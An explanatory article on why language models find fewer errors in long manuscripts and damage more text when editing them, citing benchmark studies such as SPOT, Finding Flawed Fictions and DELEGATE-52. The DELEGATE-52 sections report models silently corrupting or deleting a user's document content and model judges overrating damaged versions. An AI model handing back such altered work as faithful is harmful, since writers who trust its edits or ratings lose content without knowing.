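# Why Language Models Edit and Review Long Manuscripts Less Well, and What Helps

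## What happens when a manuscript is given to a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, chiefly by having it predict the next piece, and then train it further to follow requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Many writers now use them as first readers and copy-editors. A student might ask what is wrong with an essay, or a novelist might ask whether the plot of a whole book makes sense. The results are often good on a page or two. As drafts get longer, the models tend to find a smaller share of the problems, and their edits tend to do more damage to passages that needed no change.

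### Tokens and the context window

Before a model can process a text, software splits it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words are split into several tokens. It estimates about four characters per token, or 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens. Three quarters of a word per token is within that range and is easy to calculate with. The actual ratio depends on the vocabulary, so a fantasy novel full of invented names will usually take more tokens than a plainly written memoir of the same length.

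| Text | Words | Tokens, at ¾ word each | Tokens, by Google's range | Share of a 1-million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short essay | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,250–1,700 | 0.1% |
| Research paper | 9,000 | 12,000 | 11,250–15,000 | 1.2% |
| Novel | 90,000 | 120,000 | 112,500–150,000 | 12% |

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The manuscript, the request, any earlier conversation, and the model's answer all count towards it, as does any reasoning the model writes out before answering.

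Not long ago, whether a model could take in a whole book usually depended on the size of its context window. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) reproduces a chart from Google's February 2024 marketing for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which compares that model's window of 1 million tokens with 32,000 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo and 200,000 for Claude 2.1. A 120,000-token novel would not have fit in Gemini 1.0 Pro's window, and in GPT-4 Turbo's it would have left 8,000 tokens for the request and the reply.

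The leading language models now usually have a context window of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the page for a model released in September 2026, lists a window of 1 million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic*, an independent listing, gives the same window for Claude Fable 5.2, released that November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. The Google model that Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, shared by input, reasoning and output, according to 杨 (2026) in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Each of these windows would hold about eight 90,000-word novels.

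The window a writer gets may be smaller, because it depends on the product as well as the model. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 500,000 tokens in the ordinary chat, up to 1 million in the programming tool Claude Code, and 200,000 in Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, which is enough for the novel but not for a complete new version of it as well. Even when the window is large, limits on output can cut a long answer short.

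### How a model reads and writes

If a manuscript fits into the window, every token is available to the model, but how much each one contributes depends on attention, the operation by which the model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next step. Attention is the central part of the transformer, a design Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 and most leading language models still follow. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for example, cites their paper for that model's architecture.

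Inside the model, each token has a list of numbers, a vector, that stands for the token and what the model has so far computed about its surroundings. From this vector the model derives three others. The query works like a search term, the key like a label for other tokens' queries to match, and the value holds the content to pass on. For a token whose query is *q*, the formula is:

attention(*q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*qK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

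Here *K* and *V* are tables holding the keys and values of all the tokens up to and including the current one, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. The calculation runs in three steps:

1. The model multiplies the query with every key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives one score per token, high where query and key match well. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores in a workable range.
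2. The softmax function turns the scores into weights. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that all the weights are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
3. The model multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is what the current token takes from the text before it.

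A large model does this many times in parallel in each of its dozens of layers, with different queries, keys and values each time. One pattern of weights may link a pronoun to a name, and another may link a closing bracket to its opening bracket.

The attention weights have to add up to 1 however long the text is. About 1,300 tokens share that total in an essay, and 120,000 share it by the end of a novel. A relevant sentence can still get most of the weight if its scores are high enough compared with the others, but a longer text has many more tokens among which the weight is divided, which is one reason models miss things in long texts. Attention in these models also runs only backwards, so the model can't use chapter 19 while it processes chapter 2. It can detect a contradiction between the two only once it has reached chapter 19 or begun its answer.

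A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process with the longer text. It has no separate operation for copying text exactly, so when asked to "return the chapter with the typos fixed", it has to choose every token of the chapter again, including those that should stay the same. This is a full rewrite, and for the novel it takes about 120,000 choices in a row, nearly all of which should repeat the original.

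The more tokens a model has to reproduce, the more likely it is to change some by mistake. Suppose that it reproduces each token correctly 9,999 times in 10,000, and that its errors are independent. The essay then has about a seven in eight chance of coming back with no unwanted changes. The novel would come back with twelve altered tokens on average, and its chance of having none is less than one in 100,000. The rate is invented, and real errors do not fall at random. A model is more likely to change an odd but deliberate phrase than a common one, because the more usual wording has a higher probability, and a novel's odd but deliberate phrases may be the best thing in it.

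Rewriting also costs more than reading. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the novel costs about $0.96 to read and another $4.80 to write out again. Alternatively, the model can write a patch containing only the changed passages, which ordinary software inserts into the file.

### Three jobs for a writing assistant

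"Please edit my book" can mean several kinds of work, and a model may be good at one and poor at another.

The simplest editing task is correcting local problems, which a reader can see from one passage alone, such as a missing comma, a sentence with two main verbs, or a paragraph that makes the same point twice. This work grows in proportion to the length of the text, but in principle page 200 is no harder to correct than page 2. An editor who had only page 200 could correct it nearly as well as one who had read the whole book.

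Judging the whole is different because it depends on how passages relate to one another, such as whether the paper's conclusion claims more than its results support, or whether the middle of the novel drags. Some of these judgements are matters of taste. Others concern definite faults, such as a character who sells her car in chapter 4 and drives it in chapter 22. This is a cross-passage problem, meaning that each passage is fine by itself and the fault shows only when someone compares them. The number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of pages. If each manuscript is divided into 500-word passages, the essay has 2 passages and 1 pair to compare, the research paper has 18 passages and 153 pairs, and the novel has 180 passages and 16,110 pairs. Nobody checks every pair, but a good human editor who reaches chapter 22 remembers that the car was sold and turns back to check.

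The third job is carrying a change through the text. Suppose the novelist decides to make Marta the heroine's cousin instead of her sister. A search for "sister" finds the passages that use the word, but misses the line about "our mother", the childhood bedroom the two of them shared, and the funeral at which Marta sits in the front row with the immediate family. The model has to find every passage that depends on the old fact, including those that never mention it, decide which of them conflict with the new one (cousins can share a bedroom), and change those without touching anything else. This job therefore includes the difficulties of the other two and adds the risk of damaging the text.

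### Counting what a review finds

Most people judge a review by how it reads, so a confident list of ten sensible comments looks thorough whether the manuscript had eleven problems or two hundred. Telling the difference requires measuring both recall and precision.

Suppose a manuscript contains 20 real problems. The model reports 12 problems, of which 8 are real and 4 are not. Recall is the share of the real problems that the review found, which is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Precision is the share of the reported problems that are real, which is 8 out of 12, or 67%. The author has to dismiss 4 false alarms and doesn't know about the 12 real problems that the review missed.

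A reviewer can raise either number at the expense of the other. One who objected to every sentence would have high recall, but the report would be useless. One who mentioned only a single glaring typo would have a precision of 100% and, in this manuscript, a recall of 5%. Precision is also easier to measure, because the author can work it out by checking each item on the list. Measuring recall requires knowing about the problems that are not on the list, and for an ordinary draft no one does. Researchers often get round this by planting errors in a text and counting how many a reviewer finds.

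The retrieval figures advertised for long context windows can mislead. Retrieval means finding a passage in the text the model has been given, and according to Google Cloud's *Long context*, a guide for developers, Gemini does this with near-perfect accuracy, above 99%, in its million-token window. That is useful for a definite question, such as what colour the inspector's car is, because the question specifies what to look for. "What is wrong with this book?" gives no such guidance, so the model has to notice the car, connect it with a sale eighteen chapters earlier and recognise that the two conflict. High retrieval accuracy does not guarantee that it will do any of this.

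Breunig, who is editing a handbook on preparing input for models, recalls that in 2024 people hoped to put everything into the context window and let the model work out what mattered. Two years later, he writes that long contexts "are not a panacea". The failures he lists include superfluous material that lowers the quality of a response and parts of the input that conflict with one another. His favourite example involves a model playing a video game rather than editing prose, but his warning also applies to drafts, since most of a draft is irrelevant to any given fault and parts of it may well contradict each other.

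So a manuscript may easily fit the window and still be handled worse than its parts would be separately. One way to test this is to give a model chapter 7 alone and count how many of the chapter's local problems it finds, then give it the whole novel in a single pass, meaning one request, and count how many of those same problems it finds. The chapter is the same both times, so if the second count is reliably lower, the other chapters are the cause. Sending the chapters one by one would then seem to be the remedy for local problems, but a model that sees only chapter 22 can't know that the car was sold in an earlier chapter, so it would miss any contradiction with the sale.

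## How much worse reviews become as manuscripts get longer

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) ran a test much like the one with chapter 7, but on scientific papers. Models saw either a full paper or only the page with a known error, and four of the five found more errors when they had only the page. The gain ranged from about two percentage points to more than thirteen. Other researchers also found that models reviewed longer texts less well than shorter ones, but long texts usually differ from short ones in more than length, so length alone may not explain those results.

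### One page or the whole paper

Son and colleagues built the SPOT test set from 83 papers that appeared in 2024 or later, whose authors had acknowledged 91 errors, 59 through published corrections and 32 through retractions. The most common were faulty equations or proofs (37), duplicated or manipulated images (27), and values that disagreed between text, tables and figures (18). The papers averaged about 12,900 tokens, or about 9,700 words, and 17 or 18 images. Each model had to list every error it could find and say where it was. A reported error counted only if its location matched that of a known error and GPT-4.1 confirmed that the description matched too.

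On full papers, OpenAI's o3 did best of ten models, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, or about fifteen false alarms for every real error. No other model had a recall above 10.1%. The precision figures may be slightly too low, because the scoring counted any reported error missing from the list of 91 as a false alarm. However, when specialists checked the errors that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported on a few of the papers, they found only one real error missing from the list, a wrong unit for a surface area. Chance also affected which errors a model caught. Across four runs, o3 found 37.8% of the errors at least once, roughly double its 21.1% recall.

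For the page test, Son and colleagues used 36 cases in which a careful reader might see the error from the page alone. They left out errors in equations and proofs, which often rely on notation from elsewhere in a paper, and errors that spanned several sections.

| Model | Recall, full papers (all 91 errors) | Precision, full papers (all 91 errors) | Change in recall, page alone (36 cases) | Change in precision, page alone (36 cases) |
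|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% | +13.5 points | +4.7 points |
| o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% | +8.5 points | +3.7 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9% | 2.0% | +2.2 points | +1.6 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 6.0% | 3.0% | +2.1 points | +2.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5-VL-72B | 0.4% | 0.6% | −0.1 points | −0.4 points |

The changes can't simply be added to the full-paper figures, because those include equations and proofs, at which o3 was unusually good. The changes are also based on only 36 cases, so each case is worth 2.8 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro found about five more errors and o3 about three more, while the gains for Claude and Llama were less than one error each. Qwen found almost no errors in either condition, and Son and colleagues conclude that it had trouble recognising errors at all, regardless of the text's length.

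A bigger difficulty is that giving a model only the page with the error also shows it where to look. If a model reports five suspected errors in a fifteen-page paper, all five may be on the wrong pages, but when it has only the page with the real error, all five are on that page and one of them is more likely to be right. Part of the gain in recall may come from this. The gain in precision is even less likely to carry over to ordinary use, because an author who sends a paper page by page also has to send the pages without errors, which can add only false alarms. A fairer test would send every page separately and count everything the model reported.

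Son and colleagues also tested a way of shortening the input that doesn't reveal where the error is. They ran the models with and without the papers' figures on 48 cases in which the text alone was enough to detect the error. Without the figures, recall rose for eight of the ten models, including from 0.5% to 8.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.9% to 5.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. It fell for the two models with the highest recall on full papers, from 34.6% to 25.7% for o3 and from 13.7% to 6.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently because they had been using the figures to understand the paper. So material unrelated to an error can distract a model from it, but the same material may help a stronger model. This comparison removed only figures, and a chapter of surplus prose might have a different effect.

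### Contradictions in longer stories

The page test left out problems that span more than one passage. To test these, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, planted contradictions in old short stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends. They had a model pick a fact from the opening of a story and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original opening to the rewritten middle and end, and human readers checked that the result contradicted itself. One story opens on a "late October afternoon", but its refugees later walk through morning mist under blooming branches.

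The main set has 414 stories averaging 732 words. Half contain a planted contradiction and the rest are unaltered. A model got credit for an altered story only if it reported a contradiction and marked the clashing sentences, and for an unaltered story only if it reported no contradiction. A model that always answered "no contradiction" would score 50%. Nine English students scored 68% on a sample of 50 stories, about the same as the best model.

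Ahuja and colleagues computed the correlation between a story's word count and whether a model handled the story correctly, for each of 14 models. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. All 14 were negative, from −0.03 for GPT-4o-mini to −0.20 for GPT-4o. Thirteen were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation that far from zero less than 5% of the time. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which did badly at any length.

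With correlations of −0.1 to −0.2, length is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed on a particular story, but the average effect is larger than it sounds. Given how much the stories varied in length, the correlation of −0.17 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet corresponds to a success rate about 18 percentage points lower on a 1,000-word story than on a 500-word one. For o1, with a correlation of −0.10, the difference is about 11 points.

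Ahuja and colleagues then made a second set of 200 stories, 1,200 to 4,000 words long and averaging 2,703. These are on average 3.7 times as long as the stories in the main set, so they contain about 14 times as many pairs of sentences that might conflict.

| Model | Stories handled correctly, short → long | Planted contradictions located, short → long | Precision, short → long |
|---|---|---|---|
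| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% → 35% | 64% → 33% | 73% → 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 66% → 37% | 72% → 46% | 68% → 52% |
| o1, medium effort | 65% → 53% | 32% → 12% | 96% → 76% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 58% → 42% | 33% → 21% | 72% → 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% → 16% | 34% → 13% | 56% → 50% |
| Always "no contradiction" | 50% → 51% | 0% → 0% | none reported |

Precision is the share of stories reported as flawed that were flawed. About half the stories were flawed, so a model that picked stories at random would have a precision of about 50%, and most of the models in the table came close to that on the long stories. o1 has the best overall score on the long stories, mainly because it didn't report most of the sound ones as flawed, but it located only 12% of the planted contradictions.

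The false alarms are easier to explain than the misses. Calculating from the published rates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly reported a contradiction in about three in ten of the sound short stories and nearly two thirds of the sound long ones. A long story has more places where the model could see a problem, so this rise doesn't mean that it got worse per page. At the same rate per word as in the short stories, it would have raised at least one false alarm in about three quarters of the long ones. Some of the reports may also have been right. When people checked the model's apparent false alarms on short stories, they accepted 8 of 37 as genuine slips, and Ahuja and colleagues removed those stories before computing the final scores. Greater length doesn't explain the misses in the same way, because each flawed story had one planted contradiction however long it was, and the model located about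 half as many in the long stories as in the short ones.

Models raise similar false alarms when they review scientific papers. One chemistry paper in SPOT gave the best concentration of an acid as 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre and also described using acid at 0.2 moles per litre. o3 reported a contradiction, but the low figure referred to the final mixture and the high one to the acid before the chemists added it. According to Son and colleagues, o3 probably went wrong because the paper mentioned the final mixture's concentration only once and never showed the calculation linking the two figures.

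Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably help. On the long stories, o3-mini handled 46% correctly at low effort, 42% at medium and only 7% at high. At high effort, it reported a contradiction in nearly nine out of ten stories and rarely marked the right sentences. But on SPOT, the related model o4-mini found more errors with each increase in effort. Ahuja and colleagues saw reasoning models stick to a wrong hypothesis, which may partly explain the difference.

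### Are the longer texts simply harder?

The long stories differ from the short ones in more than length. They are all fairy tales from a different collection, and the lead author checked about two thirds of them, whereas paid readers checked the short ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop from 67% to 35% therefore combines the effect of length with the effects of any other differences between the two sets. The human score comes only from short stories, so we can't tell how much lower the English students would have scored on the long ones.

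The correlations within the main set are better evidence on this point, although the loss they show is smaller. Its stories came from the same kind of source and went through the same procedure. Ahuja and colleagues also kept only facts of moderate importance to the plot, so that the planted contradictions would neither be trivial nor ruin the story. Longer stories may still have had more complicated plots, but differences in genre and method are much less of a concern.

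Whether a review catches an error can depend heavily on how important the error is. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from artificial intelligence conferences. They used a model to map how each paper's claims, evidence and methods supported one another, and counted how many links separated each contradicted statement from a main claim. In a single review, their reviewing system, which reads a paper in several passes, caught 61% of the contradictions of main claims, 32% of those one link away and 14% of those three links away. If a larger share of the errors in long manuscripts are in minor details, reviews will miss a larger share of them even if length itself does no harm.

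The same uncertainty affects the other result from Teo and colleagues, which appears to be a simple measurement of the effect of length. They ran their system, which used Claude Sonnet 4, on 211 papers that had been withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv with a comment giving the reason. OpenAI's o3 then judged whether each review had raised the problem named in the comment. The strict rule required exactly the same problem, while the looser rule accepted a similar one. One paper had been withdrawn over a flaw in Lemma 9, and the review called the proof of Lemma 9 unconvincing. Teo and colleagues added the looser rule because that review failed the strict one.

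| Length | All papers | Similar problem raised | Same problem raised | Mathematics papers | Similar problem raised, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 pages | 90 | 32.2% | 17.8% | 37 | 35.1% |
| 11–20 pages | 79 | 25.3% | 17.7% | 46 | 21.7% |
| 21–30 pages | 42 | 14.3% | 9.5% | 22 | 13.6% |

By the looser rule, the system was less than half as successful on the longest papers as on the shortest. The counts behind the percentages are 29, 20 and 6 papers, and a standard test for a trend gives about a 3% probability of a fall this steep if length made no difference. Differences in subject don't explain the fall, because it is just as steep among the mathematics papers, which make up half the set, though with fewer papers the probability rises to about 5%. In physics, success rose with length, but there were only 16 papers. By the strict rule, the system did equally well on the two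 shorter groups and worse only on the longest.

A more serious problem is that the system may not have read the long papers to the end. It splits each paper into a main text of at most ten pages and an appendix, and in this test Teo and colleagues ran only the component that reads the main text. If the limit applied here, the model never received the pages containing later errors. Suppose errors are spread evenly over the pages, and the system reads only the first ten and finds 32.2% of the errors there. It would then succeed on about 21% of the papers in the middle group and 13% of those in the longest. The actual figures were 25.3% and 14.3%, so missing pages alone could account for nearly the whole fall.

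The author loses the same whether the model overlooked an error or never received the part containing it, because the review misses the error in both cases. But these figures are weak evidence of how well models read long texts. Teo and colleagues do report that, while developing the system, they saw a model's understanding decline as the input grew, even when the text fit within its input limit. This was one of their reasons for the ten-page limit.

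The page test on SPOT avoids these doubts about subject and difficulty because it uses the same error in the same paper both times. However, it cannot separate the benefit of less text from the benefit of knowing where to look. In the story correlations, nobody told the models where to look, but the shorter and longer stories contained different errors. It is hard to explain both results unless length itself makes errors harder for models to find, although neither result shows precisely how much harder.

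### Longer papers get higher marks

Many authors also ask a model for a score, perhaps to compare drafts. Length can distort these scores too. For *MMReview*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025) had models score 240 papers from 17 fields. The models tended to give longer papers higher scores, both when they received the papers as plain text, with length measured in tokens, and when they received images of the pages.

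A longer paper may deserve a higher score, for instance because it reports more experiments. Human scores are a check on this, and at several lengths the rise in the models' scores did not match them. Gao and colleagues conclude that models overvalue length regardless of quality. One possible reason is that models notice fewer of the faults in longer papers and so mark them down less, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

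Shortening the same papers by removing their reference lists helped the model DeepSeek-V3 decide which of two papers a conference had ranked higher, raising its accuracy from 57% to 66%. But its marks for technical soundness moved further from the human ones, with the average difference rising from 0.47 to 0.53 points on a four-point scale. Its overall marks became slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step and slightly less accurate when it answered directly. A shorter input may therefore help a model compare two papers, but there was no general gain that would justify deleting the references before every review.

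When the large models read a paper as text, their overall scores out of ten differed from the human score by about 3.5 points on average. Even the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4, was off by about 2. If a draft grows by twenty pages and its score rises from 6 to 7, the author has little reason to think that it has improved.

### What newer models change

None of these comparisons of length includes a model released in 2026. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than o3 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet and probably find more errors in texts of any length, so the low recall figures above likely understate what they can do.

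Even within the older tests, the choice of model made a large difference. When Teo and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4 in a simple reviewing program, the share of planted contradictions it caught rose from 6.4% to 16.4%. Part of the gain may again have come from length, because the original program cut off each paper after 6,500 tokens and the new version did not.

Newer, better models do not necessarily have a smaller gap between their scores on short and long texts. In the page test on SPOT, the two models that did best on full papers, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also gained the most from seeing the page alone. In the story results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 32 points on the long set, while the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B lost 22. A weak model can have a smaller gap because its score on short texts is already low. If a new model found 90% of the errors on single pages and 75% of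 the same errors in full papers, it would be far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both conditions, but its gap of 15 points would be slightly larger than Gemini's 13.5. The gap has to close if models become nearly perfect on long texts, but a high score on short texts does not prove that it has.

The texts in these tests are also shorter than a book. The longest story has 3,999 words, and the longest paper in SPOT has about 46,000 tokens, compared with 120,000 for a 90,000-word novel. A stronger model may handle a 4,000-word story easily and still not notice that a character in a novel is driving a car she sold eighteen chapters earlier. An author could better measure how well a particular model reviews a particular book by planting errors in it and counting how many the model finds.

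## How much more damage edits do in longer documents

An edit can damage passages that had nothing wrong with them, whereas a review leaves the manuscript unchanged even if it misses a problem. This damage is hard to measure because edits are supposed to change the text. If a model merges two chapters and the result is 300 words shorter, it may have removed a repetition or lost part of a scene, and the only way to tell is to compare the versions closely.

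DELEGATE-52, a test that Microsoft researchers published in April 2026, measures how much damage models do when they edit documents. A model makes an edit and then has to undo it. If it does both perfectly, the final document matches the original, so any difference in content is damage. After 20 such steps, three of the strongest models of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had damaged an average of 25% of the content. In a separate experiment on length, GPT-5.4 lost about 9% of the content in short documents and 40% in documents ten times as long.

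### Making an edit and undoing it

The researchers designed DELEGATE-52 to imitate delegated work. Microsoft's later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, defines this as work in which a user entrusts a system with many changes to an important document and checks little in between. DELEGATE-52 covers 52 fields, with documents such as accounting ledgers, recipes, Python code, music notation and fiction. It has 310 starting documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, nearly all of them real and from public sources.

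Each document usually comes with five to ten pairs of instructions. For example, one instruction might be to split a ledger into one file per expense category, and the other to merge the files back into a single ledger in the original order. If an edit would destroy information needed to reverse it, such as the original order, the first instruction also requires the model to save that information in a separate file.

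An edit and its inverse make one round trip, or two interactions. The model receives each instruction in a new conversation, so it can't look back at the original when it undoes an edit. The main experiment consists of ten round trips in a row, each starting from the document the previous one produced. Software written for each field then splits the original and final documents into parts, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, and scores how much of the content survived, from 0 to 100%. If a quarter of the parts are missing, the score can't be higher than 75%.

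A model could earn a perfect score by ignoring both instructions and returning the document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 of the edits. The model had attempted at least part of the task in 94% of them, and only part in 17%. Half-finished edits are easier to undo, so the scores may slightly overstate the models' ability.

### The same edits on longer documents

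To test the effect of length, the researchers took five documents of about 10,000 tokens each: an accounting ledger, a calendar, a playlist, a file of satellite data and a spreadsheet. They made shorter versions, down to about 1,000 tokens, by removing entries evenly from each category. All versions of a document came with the same six pairs of instructions, such as sorting the entries by date or splitting them by category. GPT-5.4 then made ten round trips on each version, with no other files in its context window.

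| Document size, in tokens | Content kept after 1 round trip | After 5 round trips | After 10 round trips | Loss after 10, converted to tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.3% | 95.9% | 91.4% | 90 |
| 2,000 | 98.4% | 91.9% | 89.9% | 200 |
| 4,000 | 94.1% | 83.1% | 79.0% | 800 |
| 6,000 | 98.7% | 84.0% | 72.3% | 1,700 |
| 8,000 | 94.1% | 74.2% | 67.4% | 2,600 |
| 10,000 | 90.1% | 72.2% | 59.9% | 4,000 |

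GPT-5.4 damaged a larger proportion of the text in longer documents. It kept about 91% of the text in the 1,000-token versions. At the same rate, the 10,000-token documents would have lost the equivalent of about 860 tokens, but they lost about 4,000, more than 45 times as much as the 1,000-token versions. An author who has seen a model handle a short text well therefore can't assume that the error rate per page will be the same in a long one.

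This comparison controls for difficulty better than the one between short and long stories, because each short document is part of the long one and the instructions are identical. But the documents are all lists, because the researchers chose fields where they could remove entries without making the document incoherent, which would be hard to do with a chapter of a novel.

The edits also differ from most copy-editing because they reorganise the whole document. A longer list has more wrong places to put an entry, so every entry becomes harder to place, whereas commas don't become harder to correct in this way. The results are probably a better guide to restructuring a manuscript than to correcting its spelling, although a model that rewrites the full text could damage any part of it in either case.

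Each figure is an average over only five documents, so small differences between neighbouring sizes mean little. After one round trip, the 6,000-token documents scored highest. But after ten, the score fell with every increase in length, by about 3.6 percentage points per 1,000 tokens. The decline can't stay that steep for long, because the score would reach zero at about 27,000 tokens, so we can't use it to estimate the score for a 120,000-token novel.

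### Damage from repeated edits

If each round trip keeps a share *r* of the content, and the losses are independent, then *r*ⁿ remains after *n* round trips. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after the first round trip. At that rate, about 56% (0.943¹⁰) would remain after ten. It actually kept 71.5%, so the later round trips did less damage on average than the first.

One reason is probably that the instructions repeat. Each document has only five to ten pairs of instructions, so a model that makes ten round trips often repeats an edit, and the content that edit tends to damage may already be gone. When GPT-5.4 made and undid the same edit ten times, it kept 87% of the content, compared with 67% when it alternated between different edits on the same documents. The other three models tested this way also did much better with a single repeated edit. The test with alternating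 edits is closer to what happens when a writer asks for a shorter draft, then a different order of scenes, then a change of tense.

In an extended test of 50 round trips, all four models tested kept losing content, though more slowly, and GPT-5.4 ended with 58.7%.

The gap between short and long documents grows with repeated editing. For each additional 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 lost about 0.7 more percentage points after one round trip and 3.6 more after ten. Repeated losses would widen the gap even if length became no more harmful in later round trips. If every round trip had caused losses at the same rate as the first, the difference between the shortest and longest documents would have grown from 7 points to 41, but it grew to only about 32.

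*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* is closer to ordinary rewriting, since it concerns prose.

In that 2026 evaluation, a model rephrased clinical notes five times, each time starting from its previous version. The researchers then trained other programs on the notes from each round. Programs that predicted whether a patient would return to hospital did about equally well after every round. Programs that assigned diagnosis codes, which depend on small details, got worse from round to round, sometimes by a large margin. A repeatedly rewritten chapter could similarly keep its plot but lose details whose absence only a careful reader would notice.

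### Large failures, deletions and corruptions

Average scores in DELEGATE-52 fall smoothly, but the scores of individual documents usually fall in large drops, with many near-perfect round trips in between. The researchers counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least 10 percentage points. These failures caused 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss, and a similar or larger share for every other model. GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 14% of runs, and at least one by the tenth in 55%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 7% and 38%. The stronger models had large failures later and less often, but they were no better at avoiding small errors.

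This makes a short trial misleading. Suppose an author tries GPT-5.4 on three documents before trusting it with a fourth. If each document has a 14% chance of a critical failure, there is a 64% chance that none of the three will have one. Checking only a few pages of an edited document can mislead in the same way, since all the damage may be in a chapter the author didn't open.

The researchers also separated missing content from content that was present but wrong. If *m* is the number of parts in the original, *k* the number in the final document and *s* the score, then:

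- deletion = 1 − *k*/*m*
- corruption = *k*/*m* − *s*

If a recipe goes in with 20 ingredients, comes back with 18, and scores 75%, deletion accounts for 10 points of the loss and corruption for the other 15. If the document comes back with extra parts, *k*/*m* is capped at 1. If the model replaces an ingredient with an invented one, that counts as corruption, because the number of ingredients stays the same.

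Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for two of the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models did less damage, but a larger share of it was hard to notice. A word count may reveal that a scene is missing, but not that the inspector's car has changed from green to grey.

Asking another model whether the two versions match is also unreliable. When GPT-5.4 rated how similar the original and final documents were in meaning, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the scores from the researchers' software. The correlation fell to 0.47 for documents that stayed about the same length. Model judges tended to overrate damaged documents that looked much like the originals.

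### Unrelated files and simple tools

In the main experiment, the context window also contained 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of files on related topics that none of the edits required. When the researchers removed these files, GPT-5.4 kept 77.8% of the content after ten round trips instead of 71.5%. GPT-5.2 improved from 66.1% to 74.5%, GPT-5.1 from 60.5% to 67.0%, and GPT-4.1 from 49.5% to 52.3%. After one round trip, the benefit was much smaller, less than half a point for GPT-5.4, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the files than without them.

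So text in the context window can do harm even when the model has no reason to edit it. When someone has worked on a book in one long conversation, the window is likely to contain old drafts, research notes and an earlier version of the same chapter. The rest of the manuscript is a less clear case, because an edit may depend on some of it.

The researchers also tested the four models as agents, and all four did worse. As agents, the models could work in several steps and use tools to read, write and delete files and run Python programs.

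| Model | Content kept after 10 round trips, without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% |

This is surprising because the tools should have helped with the unrelated files. The agents at first saw only a list of file names and opened at most about a fifth of the unrelated files, whereas the models without tools received all of them in full.

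But the tool for writing files could only create a file or replace its entire contents, so a model that used it to change one line still had to write out the whole document. The model could instead have written a Python program to change only that line, but it had no ready-made tool for making patches. The experiment therefore gives reason not to assume that any agent will protect a document, but it doesn't show how well an agent with better editing tools would do.

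### How the models did on prose

Models did best on documents with a strict, repetitive structure. According to Microsoft, the strong models damaged less than 1% of Python code on average. The researchers report that models did worse on fiction and recipes, among other fields, than on code. They scored fiction with a separate method designed for creative writing, because a story has no fixed parts to count, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with the others.

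To look for a more general pattern, the researchers measured what share of each document's words were function words, such as "the", "of" and "she", which are common in prose and rare in code and tables. GPT-5.2 preserved less of the documents with a higher share of function words, and more of the documents that often repeated the same five-word sequences. Both effects were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and they come from single round trips, so they can't explain most of the variation between documents. Still, they give no reason to expect a novel to survive editing better than the lists in the length experiment.

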